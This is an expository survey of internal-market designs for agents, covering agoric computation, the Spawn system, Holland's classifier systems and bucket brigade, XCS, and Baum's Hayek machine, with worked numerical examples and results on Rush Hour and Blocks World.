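# Internal Markets of Trading Subagents: How Bidding, Betting and Wealth Can Settle What One Agent Does

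## Subagents, prices and wealth: the idea and its origin in agoric computation

In an internal market, the parts of a single agent trade or bet with one another, and the outcome determines what the agent does or believes. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a robot or a game-playing program. Its parts are called subagents, and each acts, bids or bets by its own rule. The market has a currency, rules about who pays whom, and a running balance for every subagent. Bidding replaces the central chooser, the routine that most decision-making programs use to score the options and pick the best one.

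### A robot under three programs

Suppose three small programs, Door, Charger and Wait, share control of a robot that delivers letters in an office. Door can only drive the robot to the addressee's door, Charger can only drive it to the charging station, and Wait keeps it where it is. The robot's state is where it stands, how full its battery is and whether it holds a letter at a given moment. Each thing it can do is an action. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to a good outcome, here 8 coins for a delivered letter. Each program starts with a wealth of 10 coins. Before each move, the programs bid in an auction for the right to make it, and the highest bidder pays and moves the robot.

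The robot's battery is nearly flat. Charger bids 6 coins, Door bids 5 and Wait bids 1, so Charger pays 6 and the robot goes to charge. In the next round Door bids 7 and wins, the letter arrives, and Door collects the 8 coins. Door has now gained one coin and Charger has lost six, although the delivery would have failed without Charger. Working out how much each earlier step contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment, and internal markets try to solve this problem through payments. If Door's 7 coins go to Charger because it made the previous move, both programs finish with 11 coins. If the 7 coins go anywhere else, Charger has only 4 left and can't afford to bid 6 again, so the robot's battery eventually runs out.

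Door could bid as much as 7 because of what the charged robot was about to earn. The value of a state is the total future reward expected from it, which is 8 coins when the robot has a full battery and one letter to deliver. A program that buys control for less than this value makes a profit. A rival with the same skill could bid slightly more and still profit, so competition should push the winning bid up towards the value. The price can then reflect what a charged battery is worth without any part of the robot calculating it. Whether bids settle at the value depends on who receives the payments and on whether a subagent gains by misstating what control is worth to it. Designs differ a good deal on both points.

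Subagents can also trade in forecasts. Suppose three other programs hold 60, 30 and 10 coins, and put the chance that a crate blocks the left-hand corridor at 20, 50 and 90 per cent. If they bet in a simple market, a claim that pays one coin if the crate is there will sell for 0.36 coins, the average of their probabilities weighted by their wealth. The robot adopts 36 per cent as its belief and plans its route accordingly. If the crate is there, coins pass from the first program to the other two, and the next forecast gives their probabilities more weight. Under a staking rule called Kelly betting, the shift in wealth matches Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence.

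Wealth has a different role in these two families. In an auction for control, it buys the right to act, so a poor subagent with an excellent plan may never get to try it. In a betting market, it gives weight to a forecast, and some further rule has to turn the forecast into an action. An auction in which only the winner pays tests only the winner, whereas a settled bet takes wealth from every subagent that bet on the wrong side. For that broader test, someone has to find a question whose answer will eventually be known.

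### Hayek on scattered knowledge

The case for organizing anything this way comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can make good use of its resources when nobody knows all the relevant facts. He argued that the problem would be purely one of logic if one mind had all the data, but much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is leaving half empty or a manager's knowledge that a machine is standing idle. Statistics compiled for a central board leave out such details. Hayek concluded that decisions must be left to the people on the spot, who then need a way to learn how their choices affect everything else.

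Prices supply the information people need to respond to scarcity. Hayek's example is tin. If someone finds a new use for the metal or a source of supply disappears, the price rises and users economize. It makes no difference to them which of the two happened. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, and to the substitutes for those, while hardly anyone involved knows the original cause.

Hayek also wrote in the essay that even a single mind controlling a small economy, with complete data about it, would give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole plan. When something changed, it would adjust by those numbers rather than retrace every link between means and ends. He thought prices coordinate separate people much as these private values coordinate the parts of one person's plan. Designers of internal markets reverse the comparison and use actual prices to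 coordinate the parts of one plan.

Hayek's argument only partly applies to a single agent. In the society he describes, knowledge and purposes are scattered among people before anyone designs an institution, and only the individuals know the relative importance of their ends. A programmer who writes Door, Charger and Wait has one purpose and could pool what the three programs contain. Hayek's reasoning applies to a single agent only where pooling is impractical, or where the parts learn separately and nobody can read off what they have learned. He also claimed only that the adjustments go in the right direction on very little information, not that they are ever perfect.

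### Markets for computer time

In computing, the idea was first used to ration machines among people. Sutherland (1968), in *A futures market in computer time*, described an auction in which the price of computer time rose and fell with demand, and users could be given different priorities so that more important projects got better access. The auction also avoided the periodic swings in use that monthly schemes tended to produce. The machine was a PDP-1, which served one user at a time, and people ran the market by hand.

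Twenty years later Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed to move the buying and selling into the software. They drew on Hayek, as Caton notes in *Hayek and the Machines* (2025), and they quote him. They called the approach agoric, after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. An agoric system uses market mechanisms and is built on foundations that let each program object keep its information, access rights and computing resources to itself, or pass them on by consent. An object can be anything from a few lines of code to a large running database.

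In the version they sketched, processor time and storage space have owners, who charge the objects that use them. Objects pass these costs on to whatever they serve and may add a royalty. The user at the end of the chain pays for everything. If that user also owns the machine, the money returns to them, and the market produces only information and some overhead. An object can use this information by following a simple rule, which is to make a product only when its price exceeds the prices of its inputs. For example, storing a result is worthwhile when storage costs less than the rate of requests multiplied by the cost of recomputing the result. When memory becomes scarce, its price rises, and objects that follow the rule drop the least useful stored results without central instruction. A companion paper, Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering* (1988), worked out starting strategies for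 such a market. The market auctions processor time, with bids that rise automatically until they succeed. It charges rent for memory, and an object loses its space if no other object will pay to keep it.

Agoric computation relies heavily on ownership of resources. Miller and Drexler illustrate why with the round-robin scheduler, a common operating-system routine that gives every running process an equal turn. A process can enlarge its share by starting more processes, which leaves less time for the others. Miller and Drexler expected this to produce a tragedy of the commons, with the processor as the overused resource. If each object must pay for the time it uses, the wasteful object and its customers bear the cost of waste, and parasitic objects cannot spread. Eric Baum later applied ownership rules of this kind to the actions of a single learning agent.

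Miller and Drexler expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade" rather than markets everywhere. They borrowed the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist, which is that trading has costs, in negotiation and accounting, and below a certain size these exceed the gains. They had little evidence. They could cite laboratory markets in which people who could only make and accept bids quickly reached the prices that theory predicts, and an experiment by Spencer Star in which simple programs traded about as efficiently. They had no agoric system to measure, and used a section of the paper to explain why none existed.

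### What Spawn measured

In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) reported what they described as the first implementation of a distributed computational economy. They built it at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center to use workstations that stood idle for much of the day. The system sold slices of processor time, typically a minute long. Each idle machine ran its own sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In this design, called a Vickrey auction, a bidder's own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid anything other than what the slice is worth to it. If there was only one bidder, the slice was free.

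The buyers were Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an average by running many independent random trials and can split into as many subtasks as there are machines. Money entered at the top of each application at a steady rate. Manager processes divided it among the subtasks below them but could not create or destroy any. An application grew when prices fell, because it could afford more machines, and shrank when they rose.

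On up to nine machines, the system ran simulations at about 90 per cent of the speed they reached without a market. Applications received machine time fairly closely in proportion to their funding. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three applications with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. The match was looser on a real six-machine network, where a newcomer with 70 per cent of the funding got around 60 per cent of the resources. With 6 cents a second flowing into six machines, the price settled at an average of 0.98 cents per machine-second, against a prediction of 1 cent. When a new task doubled the inflow in another run, the price doubled within a few rounds.

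These figures show that such a market can run on real machines without behaving erratically, which was in doubt at the time. They provide less evidence about whether prices collect knowledge. In the fairness tests, each subtask bid all the money it had, so the bids reflected funding and contained no estimate of what a slice was worth. The Vickrey auction's incentive to bid honestly therefore had no effect. The predicted price of 1 cent is the money coming in divided by the number of machines, and almost any rule under which tasks spend their whole income would produce it.

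The Spawn team drew a similar lesson from a single auction with three bidders, who received $1, $2 and $3 per round and raised their bids steadily until they won. The price swung between $3 and $8, around an average of $6, which is the sum of the three incomes. Because the average was so predictable, the team proposed dropping the auction and dividing the processor in proportion to funding. Prices did prove useful in networks where each machine had only a few neighbours. Some machines there stayed more expensive than others until managers began to fund only the subtasks on the cheapest machines, and then the gap closed.

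### From processor time to goals and beliefs

In Spawn, human administrators negotiated how much money each user received, although some users could earn more by selling time on their own machines. A simulation that computed worthless averages would have kept its share of computing time for as long as its user kept paying. An agent run by an internal market cannot rely on such an administrator, because nobody knows beforehand which subagents should be believed or given control. The market itself has to produce the distribution of wealth it relies on.

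A later agoric system comes closer to this. Hall, Steinberg and Davison, in *Combining Agoric and Genetic Methods in Stochastic Design*, built an automatic design system out of small programs they called firms. Firms buy components, pay for processor time and sell finished designs to one another. The system breeds new firms from successful ones and deletes firms with low balances. In their example, one run of a firm's design routine costs $10 and yields a design whose quality averages 53 points but varies widely. A buyer already owns a design of quality 51 and will pay only for a better one. Nearly half the runs will fail to beat it, so a firm needs roughly $20 per sale to break even. Firms that sell too cheaply go bankrupt fast, those that charge too much go bankrupt slowly, and the surviving prices come to reflect the odds. Wealth here results from performance, and it stores information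 about those odds that no single firm has calculated.

Even so, the buyers in that system supply a measure of quality from outside. Goals and beliefs raise difficulties that processor time and components do not. A task with a third of the money can have about a third of the processor time, but a robot at a fork in the corridor has to choose one branch. Beliefs are not scarce goods, and paying for a forecast does not affect whether it is right. Miller and Drexler accepted that the objects in an agoric system would have diverse goals while the system as a whole "will typically have no goals". They proposed to judge its intelligence by how well it achieved goals that people set for it. That standard is reasonable for an operating system, but much less so for something that has to act in the world on its own account.

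Any agent that works this way therefore raises three questions. The first is which subagents get the wealth. It may go to those whose actions earn reward or whose forecasts come true, but it may also stay with those that happened to be rich early on. The second is which subagents gain without helping. One example is the process that multiplies itself under a round-robin scheduler. Another is a rule in Douglas Lenat's discovery program Eurisko that collected credit by attaching its name to other rules' findings. The third is whether the agent as a whole is coherent, meaning that its choices fit one consistent ranking. An agent that will pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, and then C for A ends up with what it started with and less money, even if every subagent made a sensible trade.

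## Holland's classifier systems and the bucket brigade

John Holland of the University of Michigan designed a learning program around an internal market before Miller and Drexler published their proposal. Holland, better known for inventing the genetic algorithm, introduced classifier systems in 1976, and he and Judith Reitman presented a first working version in 1978. The subagents are single rules, called classifiers. Each rule starts with a small stake and gains wealth only if the actions it contributes to lead to reward.

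### Rules, messages and bids

A rule has a condition and an action. The condition is a string of 0s, 1s and # signs, where # matches either digit. Suppose three digits record whether the delivery robot's battery is low, whether it holds a letter, and whether it is at the addressee's door. The rule "1##: drive to the charger" applies whenever the battery is low, and the rule "111: hand over the letter" applies only when all three things are true. These descriptions go on a message list that every rule can read. Rules also post messages there, so one rule can set off another, and some messages drive the motors.

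Several rules usually match at once, and they bid for the right to post. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, set the bid by a formula:

bid = c × specificity × strength

Strength is the rule's wealth. Specificity is the number of positions in the condition that are not #, and c is a small constant such as 1/8. If both of the robot's rules have a strength of 80, the charger rule bids 10 and the letter rule bids 30. Holland reasoned that a rule with a more specific condition is more likely to be relevant. Since the formula fixes the bid, no rule can gain by misstating what control is worth to it.

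A genetic algorithm supplies new rules. It picks strong rules as parents, copies them, and swaps parts of the copies. For example, cutting 1## and 011 after the first digit and exchanging the tails gives 111 and 0##. The algorithm also occasionally changes a digit at random. The new rules replace weak ones, so a rule's strength determines whether it breeds and survives as well as how much it can bid. David Goldberg described such a system in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, edited by Grefenstette (1985). Starting from random rules, it learned to control a simulated gas pipeline in normal winter and summer conditions and to detect leaks with increasing accuracy.

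### How the payments work

The bucket brigade is Holland's rule for who receives the bids. When a rule wins, it pays its bid to the rules whose messages satisfied its condition, in equal shares if there are several. It then posts its own message. If that message triggers other winners at the next step, they pay their bids to it. When the environment delivers a reward, the rules active at that moment divide it equally, which also lets a rule profit by merely being present. For a rule that acts at time t, the update is:

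s(t+1) = s(t) − b(t) + p(t) + u(t)

Here s is a rule's strength, b is its bid, p is what it receives from its successors one step later, and u is its share of any reward. Holland compared each rule to a middleman who buys from suppliers and sells to customers, with the environment as the final customer. The system only has to remember, for one step, which rules to pay, so it doesn't need a full history of which rules acted.

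In a chain of three rules that always act in the same order, suppose each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids one tenth of its current strength. Each rule pays its bid to the rule that triggered it, except the first, whose bid leaves the system because a message from the environment triggered it. The third rule also earns a reward of 100 on each run. On the first run, the third rule pays 10 and receives 100, which raises its strength to 190, while the other two each pay 10 and receive 10. On the second run, the third rule pays 19 to the second, whose strength rises to 109. The first rule gains nothing until the third run, when it pays 10 and receives 10.9.

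| Runs completed | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 101 | 125 | 344 |
| 10 | 163 | 338 | 686 |
| 20 | 391 | 647 | 891 |
| 50 | 899 | 970 | 995 |
| 100 | 998 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three strengths tend to 1,000. The third rule stops growing when its bid, a tenth of its strength, equals the reward of 100. The second stops when its bid equals the third's, and the first when its bid equals the second's. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, proved more generally that when rules bid the same fraction of their strength, every rule in a chain is equally strong at equilibrium, however long the chain. The third rule approaches 1,000 soonest, passing 900 on run 21, followed by the second on run 37 and the first on run 51.

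### The link to temporal-difference learning

At equilibrium each rule in the example bids 100, which is the value of the state it acts in. Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning, published in 1988, reaches the same number without a market. It keeps an estimate V of the value of each state and corrects it after every step, using the estimate for the state that follows:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)]

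The constant α sets how far each correction goes. Grefenstette's version of the bucket brigade multiplies the reward by the bid fraction, so that the chain above would settle at 100 instead of 1,000. A rule that bids a fraction b of its strength, and whose successor does the same, is then updated by:

s(now) ← s(now) + b × [s(next) − s(now)]

The two formulas match, with the bid fraction as α. Grefenstette pointed out that the methods Sutton analysed attach their estimates to states, whereas the bucket brigade attaches them to rules. He considered this an advantage because a large problem has too many states to list, and one rule can cover many of them. However, this causes trouble when a rule covers states of very different value.

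### Slow and fragile chains

Credit moves back one rule per run, so a rule that acts n steps before the reward gains nothing for about n runs. Holland thought this delay was less serious than it looked, because some rules could stay active throughout a plan and pass credit back across many steps at once. In his example of a plan for going home, the detailed steps depend on where the car is parked and what errands there are, but one general rule, "going home", stays active until arrival and shares in the reward. The next time the plan starts, that rule passes some of its gain directly to the rule that triggered it, however many steps lie between the trigger and the reward.

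It was less clear that classifier systems would find bridge rules for themselves. Grefenstette cited a 1987 study by Rick Riolo in which the systems struggled to assign credit over chains of about eight steps unless they had specially designed bridge rules.

Long chains of rules also proved fragile. Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, quote a 1989 review in which Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg reported that early rules in a chain tend to stay weaker than later ones, however often the sequence repeats. Wilson and Goldberg gave two likely reasons. A sequence may go wrong at any step, so an early rule is less likely than a late one to be followed by a reward. Many sequences also tend to lead into the late rules, so those rules are reinforced more often.

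The first reason follows from the condition for breaking even. Unless the environment pays a rule directly, the bids that follow it must on average be at least as high as its own. If they are lower, the rule loses money on average each time it acts, and if no bids follow, it goes broke. Suppose each of the first two actions in the three-rule chain leads to the next rule only 90 per cent of the time. The third rule still settles at 1,000, but the second settles at 900 and the first at 810.

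Those lower strengths are correct as estimates, because a state further from the reward is worth less when things can go wrong on the way. They do harm because strength also decides which rules survive. The genetic algorithm may delete the first rule as a poor one, even though the later rules earn nothing unless something starts the chain.

### Credit for reaching a subgoal

Under the bucket brigade, the payment a rule receives depends on the wealth of the next rule, which may have earned that wealth elsewhere. Grefenstette tested the consequences in a small problem with two starting points, where the best outcome was worth 1,000 from one and 300 from the other. One rule, R6, could act in two positions, leading to the 1,000 in one and to nothing in the other. He compared this to a move in the board game Othello that wins in one position and loses in another.

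A second rule, R4, led only to the losing position, so its correct strength was zero. Under the bucket brigade it reached 644, because R6 had built up its strength in the other position and kept paying R4. The rival rule R5, which led to the 300, had a strength of 300, so the system chose R4 more often than R5. Over 1,000 episodes, the system earned an average of 526 out of a possible 650.

Grefenstette compared the bucket brigade with profit sharing, which waits until the reward arrives, then collects one bid from every rule that acted in the episode and pays each a fraction of the reward. Under profit sharing, R4's strength fell to 4 and the average reward rose to 628. On a harder problem, with 288 states and eight decisions per episode, profit sharing averaged 632 and the bucket brigade 468, where the maximum was 1,000 and random moves earned 250. He warned that these results were not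 conclusive because they depended on settings that nobody had much experience tuning. Profit sharing also needs a record of which rules acted, and someone has to decide where an episode begins and ends.

The bucket brigade's strengths were still useful for identifying which rules work together, because rules that act in sequence tend towards similar strengths. Grefenstette built a hybrid called RUDI, which chose actions by profit-sharing strength and used bucket-brigade strength to keep cooperating rules together during breeding. It averaged 943 on the harder problem, against 791 for the same design without the grouping.

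Thomas Westerdale had already analysed the underlying fault in *The Bucket Brigade Is Not Genetic*, in Grefenstette's 1985 volume. He called a reward scheme safe if its expected effect is never to lower the average payoff, and he gave an example in which the bucket brigade is not safe. Rules act in the sequence h-b-c, d-b-e or d-f-g, and only e earns a reward, which is 10. About half the time b is followed by e, so b collects about 5 on average and becomes moderately rich. Since b always follows h, h also collects about 5, although it never leads to the reward. Rule d can lead to the reward, but it collects less than h because it is sometimes followed by f, which has no money, so the system learns to prefer h. Westerdale used a simplified bucket brigade, in which rules are selected by chance and don't bid, because he found Holland's version much harder to analyse.

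Westerdale, who later published *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade* (1989), still saw merit in the scheme, which he described as paying for subgoals. The condition of a rule such as b in effect specifies where the rule can succeed, and the rule before it earns its payment by bringing that condition about. If b then fails, the fault lies with b's condition for being too broad, not with the earlier rule. He also thought that rewarding subgoals was a sensible way to combat noise. A payment based on b's record averages over many occasions, whereas waiting for the final result makes every early rule's reward depend on whatever happens afterwards in that one episode.

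The strength of this defence depends on whether the system can correct conditions that are too broad. If it can, b will split into two rules, one for the situation that h leaves behind and one for the situation that d leaves behind, and the false payments will stop. Holland expected competition between rules to produce such refinements.

### General rules and their exceptions

Holland called the expected result a default hierarchy. The robot's rule "1##: drive to the charger" is a default. It is often right, but it is wrong when the robot is already at the door with the letter. The exception "111: hand over the letter" covers that case, and it wins because it is more specific and so bids more. The default then pays nothing for an action that would have lost it money, so the exception helps the default survive. Further exceptions can refine the first, and the hierarchy needs fewer rules than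 a complete list of cases.

The bid formula works against this in the long run. Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, notes that a traditional rule's steady bid equals its expected average return. Suppose each of the robot's rules comes to earn 30 whenever it acts. The default, which bids an eighth of its strength, settles at a strength of 240, and the exception, which bids three eighths, settles at 80. Both now bid 30, so the exception has lost its advantage. The default begins to win in the wrong situation again and loses strength until the exception can outbid it. Smith also finds default hierarchies unstable in a model of the rule economy, and attributes this to the rules' indifference to risk.

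Cliff and Ross, at the University of Sussex, showed that a classifier system can perform very badly when it combines general rules with long chains. They used ZCS, Wilson's stripped-down classifier system, published in 1994. ZCS has no message list and, according to *ZCS Redux*, no bids and no explicit use of specificity. It is more likely to choose an action when the rules proposing that action have greater total strength. The rules that acted on the previous step receive a share of the strength of those that match now. Each step back multiplies the payment by a discount factor, here 0.71.

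Their test was a winding corridor with food at one end. A simulated animal sensed the eight cells around it, and in every cell only one move brought it closer to the food. In a corridor of 6 cells, ZCS soon came close to the shortest route. At 9 cells its performance sometimes dropped for a while, and at 10 it sometimes fell almost to its starting level. At 14 it was rarely near the optimum. In corridors longer than 11 cells, its worst spells were worse than random wandering, and one run at 13 cells stayed that bad for about 500 consecutive trials.

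Cliff and Ross traced the collapses to two causes. Every trial ends at the cell next to the food, so even a perfect animal visits that cell 14 times as often as the far end of a 14-cell corridor. Discounting also gives rules at the far end only about 1/85 of the reward that rules beside the food receive. Rules for nearby cells therefore multiply, and in a population fixed at 400 they crowd out the few weak rules for distant cells.

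The other cause was general rules that gained their strength near the food but also applied elsewhere. The second and seventh cells look alike except for two of their neighbours, but the right move is south in one and north in the other. A rule that ignores those two neighbours matches both cells, so it grows strong in the second and then overrides the correct rules in the seventh. To isolate the effect, Cliff and Ross trained ZCS in a corridor of 4 cells and then checked which moves its rules would recommend in a corridor of 18. The rules recommended wrong moves in eight cells that the system had never visited. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* calls strong over-general rules the "Achilles' heel" of systems that select by strength.

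ZCS differs from Holland's original design, and its discounting makes rules far from the reward weaker than they would be under the plain bucket brigade. But over-general rules arise even without discounting, whenever a rule can spend in one situation what it earned in another.

### From strength to accuracy

Wilson's next system, XCS, stopped using strength as both a prediction of payoff and a measure of fitness for breeding. *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* describes how each rule keeps a prediction of the payoff its action will bring, and its fitness depends on how accurate that prediction is. Grefenstette's R6, which brings 1,000 in one position and nothing in another, would have a high average payoff but would predict very poorly. XCS would favour two narrower rules, one predicting 1,000 and the other predicting nothing, and both would be equally fit. Rules also compete for breeding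 only with others that match the same situation, so those beside the food no longer crowd out those at the far end. The population tends towards a complete map of what each action is worth in each situation, made of rules as general as accuracy allows.

XCS dropped most of the market to achieve this. A rule's wealth no longer determines whether it survives, and a rule that has never earned anything can be among the fittest. The system selects actions by comparing predicted payoffs, so it again has the central chooser that bidding was meant to replace. The change also did not remove the delay in passing credit along chains of rules. In *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, Drugowitsch and Barry note that the system is similar to Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action in each state. They propose to speed up credit by updating several earlier steps at once.

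Jürgen Schmidhuber instead kept the payments. He objected that Holland's economy could create money out of nothing. His neural bucket brigade of 1989 applied the idea to a neural network, using the connection weights as money. Units compete in groups, and only the winner in each group becomes active. The connections leading out of an active unit pay the connections that activated it, and new weight enters only as reward from outside. Eric Baum also kept the payments but changed what a winning bidder owns.

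## Baum's Hayek machine: selling the whole world to the highest bidder

Eric Baum, of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought Holland's economy went wrong because nothing in it had a clear owner, so a rule could share in a reward even if its action did harm. Baum proposed auctioning the whole world to one program at a time, where "the world" means the problem in its current state, such as the robot, its battery and the letter. Only the buyer can act on the world. It keeps any reward that follows and then sells the world to the next buyer.

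Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, called this design the Hayek machine. Baum claimed that the price of using a program comes to estimate the future reward from using it, that the market selects the program with the highest estimate, and that a newcomer can enter if and only if it can expect to do better than its direct competitors.

That first version used simple rules much like Holland's, and it solved large problems only when Baum also rewarded partial progress. A second version used an assembler-like language, but it worked badly and produced programs that nobody could read. The main results come from a third version, Hayek3, which Baum and Durdanovic described in full in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000). *Economy of Minds* (2026) applied the approach to language-model agents.

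### One owner at a time

Each subagent in Hayek3 is a small program with its own wealth, a sequence of actions and a formula for calculating a bid. In every auction, each program tries its actions on a copy of the current world and applies its formula to the resulting state. The formula gives an estimate of that state's value, and the program bids this estimate, or its entire wealth if that is less.

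The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction, takes its actions in the real world and collects any reward. It then receives the winning bid from the next auction. The first winner has no predecessor to pay, so its bid leaves the system. The world's current owner may also bid. If it wins, it pays itself, so refusing to sell costs it nothing.

Baum and Durdanovic published the bids for one solved problem in Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars forward and backward on a crowded 6 × 6 grid until a marked car can leave. Four programs solved puzzle 20, for a reward of 13. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the bids and leave out taxes and shares of profit.

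| Auction | Winner | Bid paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 (from itself) | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 | 13.000 (reward) | −0.853 |

The gains add up to 6.251, which is the reward minus the opening bid. The bids rise as the marked car gets closer to the exit, and they stay low on puzzles the system fails to solve. A1198 bid slightly too much and lost money here, although it made a profit on other puzzles.

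As in a chain of Holland's rules, bids must not fall on average from one program to the next. Baum and Durdanovic thought this explained the trouble with the first version. People who write rules by hand tend to give urgent rules high bids, wherever they come in the sequence. A high bidder may then come before a low bidder, and the high bidder goes bankrupt even if the sequence works. In Hayek3 the bid depends on the state that the program would reach, so the same program can bid low early in a problem and high near the end.

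New programs are mutated copies of successful ones. Any program whose wealth exceeds ten times a fixed starting sum creates a copy and gives it that sum. The copy then pays its parent a tenth of its profit plus a small constant amount. Every program also pays a tax of about a millionth of a unit for each instruction it executes, which favours short computations. If a program's wealth falls below its starting sum, the system removes it and returns the remaining wealth to its parent.

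Baum and Durdanovic set the starting sum equal to the largest possible reward, so a newcomer can afford any sensible bid. This largely removes the problem of the poor subagent with an excellent plan. But a newcomer has no earnings to absorb a loss. If A1198 had been new when it lost 0.741 on puzzle 20, the system would have removed it.

At first there are no successful programs to copy, so a hand-written program called Seed produces random code. The starting sum is zero until one of Seed's descendants earns a reward.

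### Why a newcomer should have to help

Baum and Durdanovic built the economy on ownership, voluntary trade and conservation of money, and cited Miller and Drexler for these principles. They argued that under these rules a new program can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns. The argument runs as follows:

1. Everything that can earn reward has an owner, so a newcomer has to buy the world before it can act or collect anything.
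2. Trade is voluntary, so no owner has to sell for less than the world is worth to it.
3. Trade between programs conserves money. Whatever a newcomer gains must therefore come from another program or from the environment.
4. The other programs are rational, in the sense that they accept only transactions on which they profit. The newcomer therefore can't gain at their expense.
5. The newcomer's profit must come from the environment, which has to pay the system more than before.

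In the office example, suppose Charger owns the charged robot, and Door bids the full 8 coins that the delivery will earn. A newcomer that only polishes the wheels would have to pay more than 8 to get the robot, and Door would still pay only 8 for it. Another newcomer picks up a second letter for the same door, worth 4 more coins. It can buy the robot for 9 and sell it to Door for 12. The newcomer gains 3 coins and Charger gains 1, and all 4 come from the extra delivery.

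The most idealized premise is that the subagents are rational, since Hayek3 starts from random code. Baum had treated rational and irrational subagents separately in a 1998 paper, *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence*, whose abstract appears in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence (Take Two)* (2008). For rational subagents, he claimed a result analogous to the first theorem of welfare economics, which says that in a competitive equilibrium nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. For subagents that know little and are not rational, he only conjectured that an economy could evolve to learn in a feasible time. He hoped that irrational programs would lose money to the others and disappear.

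The members of the Salon, a reading group, pointed out that this process requires a program to have "business sense" as well as knowledge of the problem. The system may delete a program that implements a brilliant idea but sells the result for less than the computing time cost. They also worried about charlatans, since programs may evolve ways to cheat other programs more easily than ways to solve the problem.

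The argument also holds only if incumbents bid what the world is worth to them. If Door bids only 7 for a robot worth 8, an exact copy of Door can bid 7.50 and make half a coin, although the robot still delivers the same letter. In the Rush Hour auctions, a copy of A1006 that bid 10 in the third auction would have kept a profit of 3.741 without improving the solution. Such entry does no harm and pushes the price towards the value of the state, but it doesn't raise the total reward. Baum's 1996 claim that a newcomer has to beat its direct competitors covers this case better. The payment rule gives programs a reason to underbid, because a winner that pays its full estimate makes no profit. A later design therefore charges the winner the second-highest bid.

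Money is conserved only in trades between programs. The tax and the opening bid take money out of the system, and rewards replace it. Ownership covers only the state of the world, not what a program has found out about it. Baum and Durdanovic thought that very complex problems might need programs to buy and sell information, but had not found a way to make that work.

Hayek3 also depends on every program being able to test its actions on a perfect copy of the world before it bids, which is separate from the economic argument. This is possible for a puzzle in a computer, but a robot in an office would need a good model of the office.

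### Copying a stack of blocks

The main test was a version of Blocks World, an old benchmark in planning research. It has four stacks of coloured blocks. Stack 0 is a template that the programs cannot touch, and the other three contain the same collection of colours in random order. The task is to rebuild the template on stack 1 by moving one block at a time, then declare "Done". The reward equals the height of the template, and the system gets nothing for partial progress, a wrong "Done" or running out of moves. Three colours and 200 positions allow more than 10⁹⁵ templates, so the system has to learn a general method. Training started with one block, and the problems became larger as the system improved.

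In the most successful runs, the programs could call a function named NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks on stack 1 match the template, from the bottom up to the first mismatch. With this function, Hayek3 learned within a few hundred thousand problems to copy 100-block templates almost every time. In the best run, it solved almost 90 per cent of 200-block problems in three colours. Hundreds of programs acted in sequence on such a problem, each making tens of moves, and no money came in until the end. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium 2, and the trained system solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

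The population that evolved had 1,000 or more programs. Their bid formulas were complicated, but when Baum and Durdanovic simplified them with algebra software, they all came to roughly this:

bid = A × NumCorrect + B

A and B were nearly constant for each program. The programs fell into three groups, which Baum and Durdanovic named cleaners, stackers and closers. The few cleaners moved several blocks off stack 1. They had a positive B, so they won early, when stack 1 held wrong blocks and NumCorrect was small. About 1,000 stackers shuffled blocks on the other two stacks and added several to stack 1, each in a different way. The stacker whose moves would raise NumCorrect most made the highest bid, so the auction in effect searched through hundreds of short plans and chose the best. Closers bid like stackers but with a slightly higher B, and they output "Done". They won once the copy was complete,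 because any other program's moves would then have lowered NumCorrect.

This strategy sometimes failed when the next block it needed lay under five or ten others, which happens more often with more colours. With 10 or 20 colours, some runs grew to 3,000 programs, and the system reliably solved problems of up to 50 blocks.

The reported scores leave out problems on which a new program appeared. New programs often caused failures, so the system's average earnings during training were lower than its scores. Anyone using the trained system could avoid these failures by switching off the creation of new programs.

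NumCorrect is a substantial hint, since the evolved bids are little more than a multiple of it. Without it, the programs had to evolve a substitute from basic instructions. The resulting loop compares the two stacks position by position but doesn't check for empty positions. Programs using it solved problems of about 50 blocks.

Random mutation rarely added the missing check, because doing so required a large change to the formula in one step. Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that runs one of two alternatives at random, along with mutations that can later make the choice permanent. A formula that is right half the time then earns some profit, so it can survive until a mutation makes it right every time. With this instruction, Hayek3 consistently discovered the exact NumCorrect formula. But the runs became perhaps 100 times slower, because a long loop replaced a single built-in instruction.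 After a week, the system reliably solved only 20-block problems.

### How other methods did in 2000

Baum and Durdanovic tried several other methods on the same task, including a neural network trained by temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each state. The network solved problems of four blocks without NumCorrect and about eight with it. Beyond eight, its performance repeatedly crashed and recovered as it learned. It saw only the top five blocks of each stack, because it needed a fixed number of inputs. Its task was easier than Hayek3's, since the experimenters told it when the copy was complete.

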